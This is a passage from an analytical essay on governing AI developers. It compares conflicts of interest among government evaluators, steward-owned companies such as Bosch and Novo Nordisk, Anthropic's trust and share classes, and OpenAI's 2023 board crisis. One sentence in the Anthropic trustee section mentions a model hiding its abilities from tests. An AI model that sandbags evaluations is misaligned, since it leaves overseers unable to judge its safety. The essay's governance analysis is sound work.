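Government agencies can lose staff when private firms pay more. Tabakovic and Wollmann name this pay gap as one of the main reasons for high turnover among patent examiners. After two years, an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000. They write that law firms pay examiners without a law degree $100,000 or more, and new patent attorneys as much as $160,000.

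The pay gap in AI is much wider. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000, and the British institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000. Leading developers often pay experienced researchers several times as much, mostly in shares that an official could not keep.

Becker and Stigler wanted officials to earn more than they could elsewhere, so that dismissal would cost them money. But an evaluator on $190,000 who could earn $600,000 at a developer would get a $410,000 raise by being dismissed, unless the reason for the dismissal put employers off. In their formula, *w* − *v* is negative, so the threat of dismissal would not give the evaluator a financial reason to be honest even if detection were certain. Governments have to rely instead on criminal penalties, reputation and the evaluator's belief in the work.

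Belief in the work has been enough to attract some very good people. The British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. Keeping a whole team long enough to build up experience is harder, because each year of government work makes its members more valuable to developers.

Tighter rules on leaving would make recruitment harder. deHaan and colleagues expect that the SEC would have to pay its lawyers more or hire weaker ones if they could not leave for the private sector. Tabakovic and Wollmann found favouritism but are also cautious about cooling-off periods, because the prospect of a better job may draw talented people into government and make them work harder there.

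Paying evaluators more would cost little by the industry's standards. An extra $500,000 a year for each of 100 evaluators comes to $50m, a quarter of what Anthropic alone expects to spend each year on its evaluation work with Accenture. The bigger obstacles are civil service pay scales and voters' likely reaction to inspectors who earn more than the president.

Governments can also hire outside experts for individual projects. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four ways of developing tests: a government institute can work alone, work with contractors, give grants to outsiders, or leave the work to the AI companies. An institute working alone is the most independent and can use classified information, which matters for tests about biological weapons, but it needs a lot of resources. Companies have the most expertise and the clearest conflict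 of interest. Working with contractors gives officials technical help while leaving the judgments to them, though it takes time to coordinate.

Those specialists may also depend on AI companies for the rest of their income. Section 208 covers government employees but generally not contractors, so an institute that hires contractors has to write its own conflict-of-interest rules into each contract.

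## Companies controlled by people who cannot take the profits: Bosch, Novo Nordisk and Patagonia

Regulators oversee companies without sharing in the profits. In some companies, the people or bodies that hold the controlling votes cannot take the profits either, an arrangement supporters call steward-ownership. According to a column in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, nobody can sell the votes for gain, and they pass to successors who know the company and share its values. The company reinvests its profits, gives them away or uses them to pay for capital.

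Some of these arrangements are more than a century old, so they provide a much longer record than AI can of how people use control rights when they have no payoff rights.

### Three ways to divide the rights

A charitable foundation, Robert Bosch Stiftung, owns about 94% of the German engineering group Bosch but has no influence on its strategy. According to Bosch (2024), about 93% of the votes belong to a separate trust company, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, which owns 0.01% of the capital. The founder's descendants hold the other 7% of the votes through 0.001% of the capital. They gave nearly all their other shares to two nonprofit bodies in a restructuring (Robert Bosch Stiftung, 2020).

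By Hu and Black's definition, the trust company is an empty voter, since its share of the votes is 9,300 times its share of the capital. But it has not bet against Bosch, so it is more like the investor who passed her risk to the bank than the hedge fund that gained when the price fell.

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, only partly separates control rights from payoff rights. Its A shares carry ten votes each and its B shares one. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* page lists A shares with a face value of 107.5m kroner and B shares with 339m, so the A shares make up 24% of the capital but have 76% of the votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all the A shares and some B shares through a holding company. It has 77.3% of the votes and 28.1% of the capital, according to Novo Holdings' *Our organisational structure*. The foundation's articles forbid it to sell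 the A shares.

The foundation therefore has a substantial stake. If it blocked a drug that would have earned Novo Nordisk a billion kroner, its share of the lost profit would be 281m kroner.

Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the American clothing company Patagonia, and his family gave the company away in 2022. Patagonia's *Kicking off its next 50 years, the company is "going purpose" instead of "going public"* explains that the Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting stock, 2% of the total. The Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that campaigns on the environment, received the other 98%, which has no votes. The trust decides who sits on the company's board and whether to change its charter, according to The NonProfit Times' *Patagonia Founder Transfers Ownership To Boost Climate Advocacy*. The Kenan Institute, a business research centre, noted that the family and a few close advisers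 would oversee the trust. The Chouinards therefore kept much of their control after giving up the profits.

| | Bosch | Novo Nordisk | Patagonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has most of the votes? | Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, 93% | Novo Nordisk Foundation, 77.3% | Patagonia Purpose Trust, 100% |
| How much of the capital does it own? | 0.01% | 28.1% | 2% |
| Who owns most of the capital? | Robert Bosch Stiftung, 94% | Mostly outside investors | Holdfast Collective, 98% |

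### The golden share

Stewards who hold all the votes could end the arrangement by rewriting the articles to pay themselves dividends, or by selling the company and finding a way to share the proceeds. A golden share, like the one the US government holds in US Steel, can prevent this. In a steward-owned company, the holder of the golden share can veto a sale or any change to the rules that keep votes and profits apart. In 2018 the German search engine Ecosia gave such a veto to the Purpose Foundation, an outside body that holds similar vetoes for several companies.

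The holder of a golden share gains nothing from using it to block a sale, but there is little risk of neglect, because sales are rare and easy to recognise, and the holder only has to refuse. A veto over the release of AI models would take far more work, since the holder would have to find out several times a year whether a danger was real.

A veto can also block a sale that would have been good for the company. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell it, but gave up after Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale. Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick concluded from the share price's reaction that the trust's control was costing shareholders a lot of money. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, reply that Hershey's shares beat both its industry and the Dow Jones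 index over the four years around the episode.

### How the companies have done

Most of the evidence comes from Denmark, where foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest companies. American tax law has largely prevented such arrangements since 1969.

If Alchian and Demsetz were right, the Danish companies should perform badly. The foundations' boards usually choose their own members, whose average age is 64. They earn a fixed fee of about $13,000 a year, a third of what directors of listed companies get, though some earn nothing. Shareholders cannot vote them out, and nobody can take over the companies without their consent.

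Yet Hansmann and Thomsen report that from 1982 to 2008 these companies earned about the same return on shareholders' money as family firms and widely held companies, and their earnings were steadier. They also urge caution about the comparison. Foreign buyers often acquire the most profitable ordinary companies, which then drop out of the figures, while foundations refuse to sell. A foundation short of capital may pursue only its best projects, which raises the average return but leaves other good projects undone. Smaller foundation-owned firms also tended to do worse than other companies, while larger ones tended to do better.

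*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares 394 Danish foundation-owned firms with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012. It estimates that a foundation-owned firm had a 30% chance of surviving beyond the age of 40, compared with 10% for the others. Foundation-owned firms also took less financial risk. Shareholders' money financed 52% of their assets on average, compared with 42% for the others, so they had less debt to repay in a bad year.

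Managers of foundation-owned firms were less likely to leave, once the number of managers in each firm was taken into account. In ordinary years, a foundation-owned firm lost about 0.07 fewer top managers than a similar firm. After a year of losses, the gap disappeared, and foundation-owned firms lost managers faster than family firms did. This suggests that the owners were patient rather than complacent, although the pattern was not clear among large firms and the data do not distinguish managers who were fired from those who left by choice.

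Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, matched listed foundation-owned companies around the world with others of similar size in the same industries. Their sample covers 296 companies from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies earned 12.1% a year on their assets before interest, tax and depreciation, compared with 10% for the others. Share prices also reacted better to acquisitions announced by foundation-owned companies, though acquisitions are where one would expect unsupervised managers to waste money. However, *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* found that foundation-owned firms performed somewhat worse financially than matching family firms. Schröder and Thomsen claim only that foundation ownership is competitive, not that it is superior.

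### Strong companies, strong founders

Founders rarely leave a failing company to a foundation. They usually make the gift late in life, perhaps 30 years after starting the business, so companies that collapse in their first decade are not counted as foundation-owned failures. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also looked at firms that had reached the age of 30. By age 60, 80% of the ordinary firms had gone, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones.

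That is a big gap, but selection could explain part of it. If a founder hands over a company when it is 45 years old, the company must have survived until then, and it was probably stronger at 30 than most companies of its age.

Schröder and Thomsen argue that selection cannot explain their results, because the foundations in their sample had held their shares for 44 years on average, while unusually high profits tend to fade within about five years. But the sample begins in 2001, so it excludes foundations that lost their companies before then, which partly explains the long average holding period.

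The research also has a mild conflict of interest, because industrial foundations helped to fund some of it. Steen Thomsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, co-wrote all the favourable studies above. Nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, helped to fund the 2018 study of survival. The original article did not mention this funding, and a correction added it the following year (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019, *Corrigendum*). Several foundations, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, also supported the 2025 study. The papers describe their weaknesses openly, but the results would be more reassuring if researchers whom the foundations had not funded found the same.

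Most of the Danish foundations also have a payoff right, even though their directors do not. In Hansmann and Thomsen's sample of 110 companies, 58% belonged entirely to a foundation, which therefore had all the votes and a claim on all the dividends. A foundation board that uses dividends to fund medical research has good reason to want large dividends. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, by Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, describes one type of nonprofit-controlled company as a way to generate income for the nonprofit.

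The Danish evidence therefore helps show what happens when the people in charge have no personal payoff. It is much less useful for understanding Bosch and Patagonia, where one body votes and another collects nearly all the profit.

### What replaces the profit motive

The directors' average age is 64, so career ambition is unlikely to motivate them in place of profit. Hansmann and Thomsen also found little sign that directors enriched themselves through side deals, though such deals are hard to detect. They suggest that directors come to see themselves as the founder's heirs, with a duty to keep the company successful. Concern for their reputation probably motivates them too, because the failure of a company such as Carlsberg or Maersk would be front-page news in Denmark.

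Boards that choose their own successors can pick people who share this sense of duty. They can also pick people who share their mistakes.

Foundations seem to oversee their companies better from some distance. Hansmann and Thomsen scored that distance by giving each foundation a point for each of several features, such as sharing no more than two directors with the company, having a separate office, or controlling a second company. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets 1.1 percentage points higher, which is a lot when the average was 5%. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, and the rest earned 3.8%. Returns were higher with one or two shared directors than with none, presumably because those directors could tell the foundation what was going on.

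High profits could lead to high scores rather than the reverse, since a profitable company can more easily afford a separate office for its foundation. Hansmann and Thomsen checked this with older data and found that a foundation's score in 1998 predicted its company's profits in 2003–2008, but high profits in 1998 did not predict a high score later. They acknowledge that 1998 might have been an unusual year.

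### When stewards fail

Denmark's savings banks did much worse under foundations. A 1988 law let cooperative savings associations become listed companies controlled by foundations. Seventeen did, but only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and Hansmann and Thomsen report that foundation directors were partly blamed for monitoring them poorly.

Until Parliament dropped the requirement in 2011, the law required more than half of each foundation's board to sit on the bank's board as well, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the banks had not separated decision management from decision control, even though no profit-taking owner controlled them. Hansmann and Thomsen also point out that these banks had no celebrated founder to inspire a sense of duty. Seventeen banks are too few to test either explanation,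 especially since banks with ordinary shareholders also failed in the crisis.

Danish foundation directors who are idle or mistaken are very hard to remove. The state regulator can replace directors for gross violations, but not for inefficiency or low profits, and Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case. Private citizens generally cannot sue them for mismanagement. A few outsiders can choose directors. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of Carlsberg's foundation, and company employees may elect a third of a foundation's board, though they did so in only 21% of the foundations studied. At Patagonia, the Holdfast Collective owns 98% of the stock but cannot use it to vote against the trust.

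An overseer of AI with this security could refuse a billion-dollar release without fear of being dismissed. The same security would protect an overseer who approved a release without reading the test results.

Stewards can, however, remove the people below them. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by more than half, its foundation wanted to change the company's board faster than the board did. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, became chair of the company too. Since 2011 Danish law has barred one person from chairing both a savings bank and its foundation. Novo Nordisk's foundation did act, but it also had a lot of money at stake, and the other shareholders could not have outvoted it if it was wrong.

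### Keeping a company going or holding a product back

The performance studies measure whether a company stays profitable and in business, but an overseer of AI may have to stop a profitable product because it could hurt people who never bought it. The riskier release in the earlier example would look like good stewardship if judged by return on assets, even though its expected harm to outsiders was twice the company's gain.

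A steward's sense of duty might even favour the release. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which Hansmann and Thomsen call typical, puts the company's continuation first and charitable giving second. A director who took such a charter seriously would worry about losing ground to a rival. Bosch says its trust company's task is to protect the firm's long-term existence and financial independence. The charitable side stays out of such decisions by design. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* quotes a 1972 remark that the split lets the foundation do its work "without thereby questioning the company's own business practices".

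Those practices sometimes needed questioning. Bosch supplied engine-control units whose software helped carmakers, including Volkswagen, to cheat on diesel emissions tests, and in 2019 it accepted a €90m fine for lapses in supervision. No public evidence suggests that the trust company's partners knew about the cheating. Managers still have sales targets when the owners have no claim on the profits, and a distant owner is unlikely to notice a problem in software.

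Schröder and Thomsen's companion study, *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), has the closest evidence on harm to outsiders. It found that listed foundation-owned companies had better environmental and social ratings than similar companies, and made larger commitments to cut emissions after the Paris climate agreement. This is mildly encouraging, but such ratings depend heavily on what companies disclose, and it is easier to promise lower emissions than to withhold this year's best product. Patagonia's trust would be a better test because its purpose is environmental, but it has held the votes only since 2022, and the company publishes few financial figures.

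The work of a foundation board is also slower than overseeing AI. The companies in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample changed their chief executive about once every 15 years, which a part-time board can handle. A board overseeing AI may have to judge several times a year whether a model is safe to release. That takes technical knowledge and a lot of time, and few people would do it for $13,000.

AI developers also need far more outside money. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their growth from their own cash flow. The leading AI developers have raised tens of billions of dollars from investors who expect a return, so OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust have to share their companies with people with a very large stake in the next release.

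## Anthropic: a trust and founders whose special shares carry votes but no profits

Anthropic has tried to take investors' money without giving them control. Anthropic (2026) announced in November that it had sold about 1.1 billion shares to the public at $83 each. The buyers have a claim on the profits but almost no influence over how the founders and directors run the company.

Anthropic only partly fits the model of steward-ownership. Most of the power lies in three special classes of share that carry votes but no right to profits. The trust that elects most of the directors fits the model because its members own no part of the company, but the founders and employees fit it much less well because they also own ordinary shares.

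### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it? | What does it vote on? | Does the share carry profits? | Does the holder have a stake elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No | No, the trustees own no equity |
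| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | Most other matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No | Yes, about 240 million Class A shares each |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No | Yes, through ordinary equity |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Most other matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes | Varies |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes | Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic computing power |

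Class F is a single share that always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many other shares Anthropic issues, so the Class A holders would lose to it even if they all voted the same way. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days.

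Class T is also a single share, and it has no expiry date. It elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' share decides who fills the other three seats, so the trust and the founders together choose the whole board. Class T has no say in general votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the two powers together, since they apply to different votes.

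Class N shares have the opposite combination of rights. Anthropic has put 846.8 million of them, about 5% of the company, into a charitable Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70bn at the offering price. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fund is separate from the trust. This separation matters for the trustees' independence because, unlike the board of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, they have no grants to fund from the company's profits.

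### Shares without profits, holders with them

The Class F share gives the founders no payoff rights, but their Class A shares do. At $83 a share, each founder's 240 million shares are worth about $20bn, and all seven founders' shares about $139bn. If 846.8 million shares are 5% of the company, there are about 17 billion in all, and each founder owns about 1.4%. This is lower than the 2% that Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in August for Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

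The founders therefore own about a tenth of Anthropic and control at least half of the general vote. Hu and Black would call some of those votes empty. But unlike the investor who passed her risk to a bank, the founders would lose a great deal of money if the share price fell.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would leave each with about $4bn at the offering price. The pledge greatly reduces a founder's personal payoff but has less effect on their stake in the outcome. If a successful release raises the share price by 5%, a founder who keeps the pledge gains $200m, and the causes they support gain $800m. A founder who cares about those causes could want the release as much as one who planned to keep all the money.

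The founders would lose their votes if they gave away all their shares. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that their control would last as long as three of them kept a minimum number of shares. Lichtenberg writes that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say, which implies a minimum of about 4.8 million shares, worth $400m. Anthropic therefore applies two opposite theories of oversight, requiring the founders to have a stake to keep their votes and the trustees to have none.

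Suppose the directors the trust elected block a release, and the share price falls by 5%. Each founder would lose about $1bn on paper and an employee with $5m of shares would lose $250,000, but the trustees would lose nothing. Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of management and investors in July, when the trust appointed the economist Ben Bernanke as its newest member.

The directors the trustees elect are not necessarily as independent as the trustees themselves. In its 2023 account of the trust, Anthropic noted that companies often pay directors in shares to align them with shareholders. A trustee with no stake in the company could therefore elect a director with a large one, and it is the directors who vote on what the company does.

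### What the trust can do

Anthropic justifies the trust as a way to protect outsiders from harm. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm its products do to them, but the general public cannot. Only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have good reason to put shareholders first. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may weigh the public's interests, but no one outside the company can make them do so. Anthropic created the trust to press directors to consider those interests. It expected the trust to leave ordinary business alone and concentrate on extreme events, for instance by making sure that managers test new models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first.

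The trustees' main power is to elect and remove directors. They also advise management, and the company must notify them before it takes certain steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), gives two examples from the company's certificate of incorporation: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the shares.

Accounts differ on whether this amounts to a veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can block important decisions. Popular AI reports that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Both accounts can be true if the trustees block decisions through the directors.

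If the trustees learned on a Monday that the chief executive planned to release a model that Friday, and thought the release too dangerous, they could ask the four directors they elected to stop it and replace any who refused. Those directors could then order the chief executive to wait, and dismiss him if he did not. This process works if the trustees hear about the release in time, understand the danger and act within days. It is unclear who makes the final decision on a release. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

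An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustees neglect them, but Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated purpose instead. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed it, explains that the company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. All of these have payoff rights, so they have much more reason to sue trustees who cost them money than trustees who overlook a dangerous release.

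### Who can overrule the trustees

The original design allowed three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. Until they gained the right to elect a majority of the board, the trustees could instead agree on a change with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also impose a change without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this last route a failsafe that protects shareholders from the trustees. The required majority would grow as the company gained experience with the trust and developed more powerful technology.

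Critics soon focused on the failsafe, including in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Outsiders also had trouble finding out what majority it required. Longterm Wiki, a database that relies on software to check its entries, gives two possible thresholds for the period from late 2025. One is 85% of the voting power, but that figure is only a rough guide. Loops read the certificate as Anthropic amended it in September 2026, found no clause that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

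The public offering changed who can overrule the trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they hold the Class F share, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. For comparison, if 85% of the general vote were required, the founders, with 50.1%, would also need about 70% of the Class A votes. Employees may be easier to persuade than outside shareholders, since they work for the founders and would lose money from the same decisions.

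Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, a traditional defence against takeovers, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL.

It is sensible to have some way of overruling the trustees, because they could do a lot of damage to a company this large if they were as secure as Danish foundation directors. But the people who can overrule Anthropic's trustees have a stake in the company, and it will influence them most when the trustees have just blocked something profitable. Trustees who know this may avoid a confrontation, so the override can weaken them even if nobody uses it. It would be better to give the power to a public body with no shares in Anthropic.

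The employees could also refuse to go along with the founders, who can't overrule the trust without them. Many people join Anthropic because they take the dangers of AI seriously, and Class E would give them a say in whether to overrule the trust.

### How the trust has used its power

The trust was slow to fill the seats it was entitled to. A comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a schedule under which the trust could elect two of the five directors from July 2024 and three from that November. Its first appointee, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined in May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later. The trust did not have a majority until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined Kreps, Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, as its fourth appointee on a board that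 by then had seven members.

That majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left the board with three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for more than four months, in a year when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, the trust's directors could not outvote management and the investors' representative.

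It is hard to know how much to blame the trustees for this. Few people understand the business, have no conflicting interests and want the job, and Anthropic itself took a year to find the first trustees. But the trustees lose nothing from a vacancy, and Alchian and Demsetz would have predicted that people with no claim on the residual would be slow to fill one.

Little is publicly known about the trust's other activities. There are no public reports that it has removed a director or opposed the managers over a release, but it could have settled disagreements privately.

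Two of the trust's four appointed directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has run a drug company, so he has experience of holding back a product until its trials are finished. But none of the four came from AI safety research. A critic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, complains that at least one of them has shown no visible concern with extreme risks, and argues that fundraising and competition drive the company's decisions more than its formal safeguards do.

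Because a disinterested trust controls its board, Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, who owns about $20bn of shares, on that committee.

### Four trustees with other jobs

The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation. Of the five, only Neil Buddy Shah remains. He chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. In October one of the five seats was empty, and the other trustees were Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

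Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of these four made a career in it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good-governance body and not an AI safety body. That seems right, though it is not necessarily a fatal flaw. Bernanke has seen what happens when regulators trust an industry's own account of its risks. Stubbs helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which meant following evidence that most of his field did not expect. Such experience is useful for deciding whether to believe a company, but it does not help much with deciding whether a particular test would catch a model that was hiding its abilities.

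Technical staff could fill that gap. Under the 2023 agreement, the trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. Two or three researchers who worked only for the trust and could read outside evaluators' unredacted reports would probably help more than adding a fifth distinguished trustee.

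The trustees' limited time is a more serious problem. Shah and Fontaine each run an organisation, Stubbs is a professor, and Bernanke has a post at the Brookings Institution. They may have to assess several major releases a year as well as choose directors. Neither Anthropic nor Morley and colleagues mentioned the trustees' pay when they described the trust in 2023. A flat fee that did not depend on their decisions would not compromise the trustees, and a large enough one could pay for a day or two of their time each week. But Gujarat's auditors, who did better work for a flat fee, also faced re-checks, and nobody re-checks the trustees' work.

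Each trustee serves for one year, and the trustees elect their own successors. Morley and colleagues present the short term as a form of accountability, because it makes the trustees reconsider one another often. It should help them remove a trustee who neglects the work, but it would also make it easy to drop one whom the others found difficult. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments, and Anthropic's board picked the original five. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and said the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trust's independence.

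Trustees can also have a career interest in the company. In August Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he was lenient with the company as a trustee, and someone with his record had plenty of other choices. But later trustees can see from his move that an executive job is possible, and such jobs usually come with shares. Anthropic could go further than the federal rule on job talks and bar trustees from working for it for two years after they leave. People already prominent in other fields would give up little by agreeing.

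### Should safety staff own shares?

Anthropic's employees do much of the work that the directors and trustees use to judge whether a model is safe, and their Class E votes could help decide a dispute over the trust. Most of them also have a financial reason to want the company to grow.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, announced his move in late 2025 in a post called "Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic". A critic argued in the comments that people who do safety work at an AI company should refuse its equity because of the conflict of interest. Carlsmith replied that this norm would make it harder to recruit people for safety work, and that the company's leaders have a larger conflict.

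The case for refusing equity holds even if everyone is honest, since the bias that Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found in their volunteer auditors seemed sincere. A researcher with $5m of shares is in a similar position when deciding whether an ambiguous result is alarming, and rechecking the result will not show which answer was right. Equity also makes it expensive to leave in protest, since companies usually hand it over in stages and an employee who resigns forfeits the rest.

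Carlsmith's point about recruitment is strong if refusing equity means taking a large pay cut. The people who could afford that would mostly be rich already, or so convinced of the danger that their judgment might be biased in the opposite direction from a shareholder's. Fama and Jensen raised a related objection to choosing decision-makers for their wealth. But a company can replace shares with cash. If Anthropic had 200 safety staff who each received $2m of shares a year, paying them in cash instead would cost $400m a year, or about 0.3% of the $131bn that Mowshowitz reports it had on hand. Some candidates would still turn the job down because they want the chance that the shares will triple, and it is unclear whether a company should want to keep them.

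His other reply is right about the size of the conflict. A founder with $20bn of shares has 4,000 times as much at stake as a researcher with $5m, and an honest warning from the researcher will not do much good if the founder is determined not to believe it. Still, the researcher's $5m may be nearly everything they own, while a founder who loses half of $20bn is still very rich, so the difference in motive is smaller than the difference in dollars. If the people at the top have a conflict that nobody can remove, it becomes more useful for their advisers to have none.

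The best rule probably depends on the job. Other people can test a safeguard, so giving its builders a stake in the company does limited harm and may even encourage their work. It is much harder to check someone's opinion on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic could start by paying the people who make that judgment, who might number a few dozen, in cash rather than shares. It could also ask them to sell the shares they already have, now that they trade publicly. Their salaries would still depend on the company's survival, but a 5% fall in the share price would no longer cost them anything.

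## OpenAI: from directors without shares to a foundation with shares

As far as outsiders know, Anthropic's trustees have never overruled the company's shareholders. OpenAI's directors, who held no shares, tried something similar in November 2023 when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but they had to take him back four days later. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit that controls it became one of its largest shareholders.

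### A board mostly without shares

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created for-profit subsidiaries that could sell equity to investors and grant it to staff. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organization. Its directors owed their duties to the charity's purpose, and in general only they and the state attorney general could sue to enforce those duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*.

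When OpenAI announced the change, it said that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and that directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In 2023 the three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, owned no equity, and Altman owned none directly. The other two directors, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, were co-founders who worked at the company and had a stake in it.

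Investors agreed to cap their profits at no more than 100 times what they had put in, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. On paper this made the nonprofit the residual claimant, but it would receive that money only after investors had reached their caps. At the highest multiple, Microsoft could have collected $1.3 trillion on its $13bn before the cap cost it anything, while all of OpenAI was worth less than $90bn in late 2023. The cap therefore can't have done much to reduce anyone's interest in profit.

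### Four days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as board chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and much of its money, had almost no warning.

By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and late on Tuesday the directors agreed to it. Of the four who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board, alongside two new members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

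Many employees had money at stake that weekend. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86bn, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee who had planned to sell $2m of shares could have lost most of that money if the company collapsed, and would have gained nothing financially by defending the directors.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers with a large interest in future profits. The idea extends a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about how companies lose their principles. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a careful company and raise its profits by cutting safety work. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan but knows that one sale won't decide the outcome, so most of them sell. If directors expect this, they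 cut the safety work themselves. OpenAI was protected from such a takeover because its investors could not remove the directors or sell the company without the directors' consent. But it had also given large profit interests to its superstakeholders, who could get their way without votes because OpenAI depended on their labour and computing power.

We can't tell from the letter alone how much the money mattered. Altman was popular, the directors had given the staff no reason to side with them, and people find it hard to refuse to sign something when nearly all their colleagues have.

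### What the directors knew and what they told people

The directors may also have lost because they handled the dismissal badly. The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors had moved fast, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. OpenAI has never released the full report, and the directors who commissioned it had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back.

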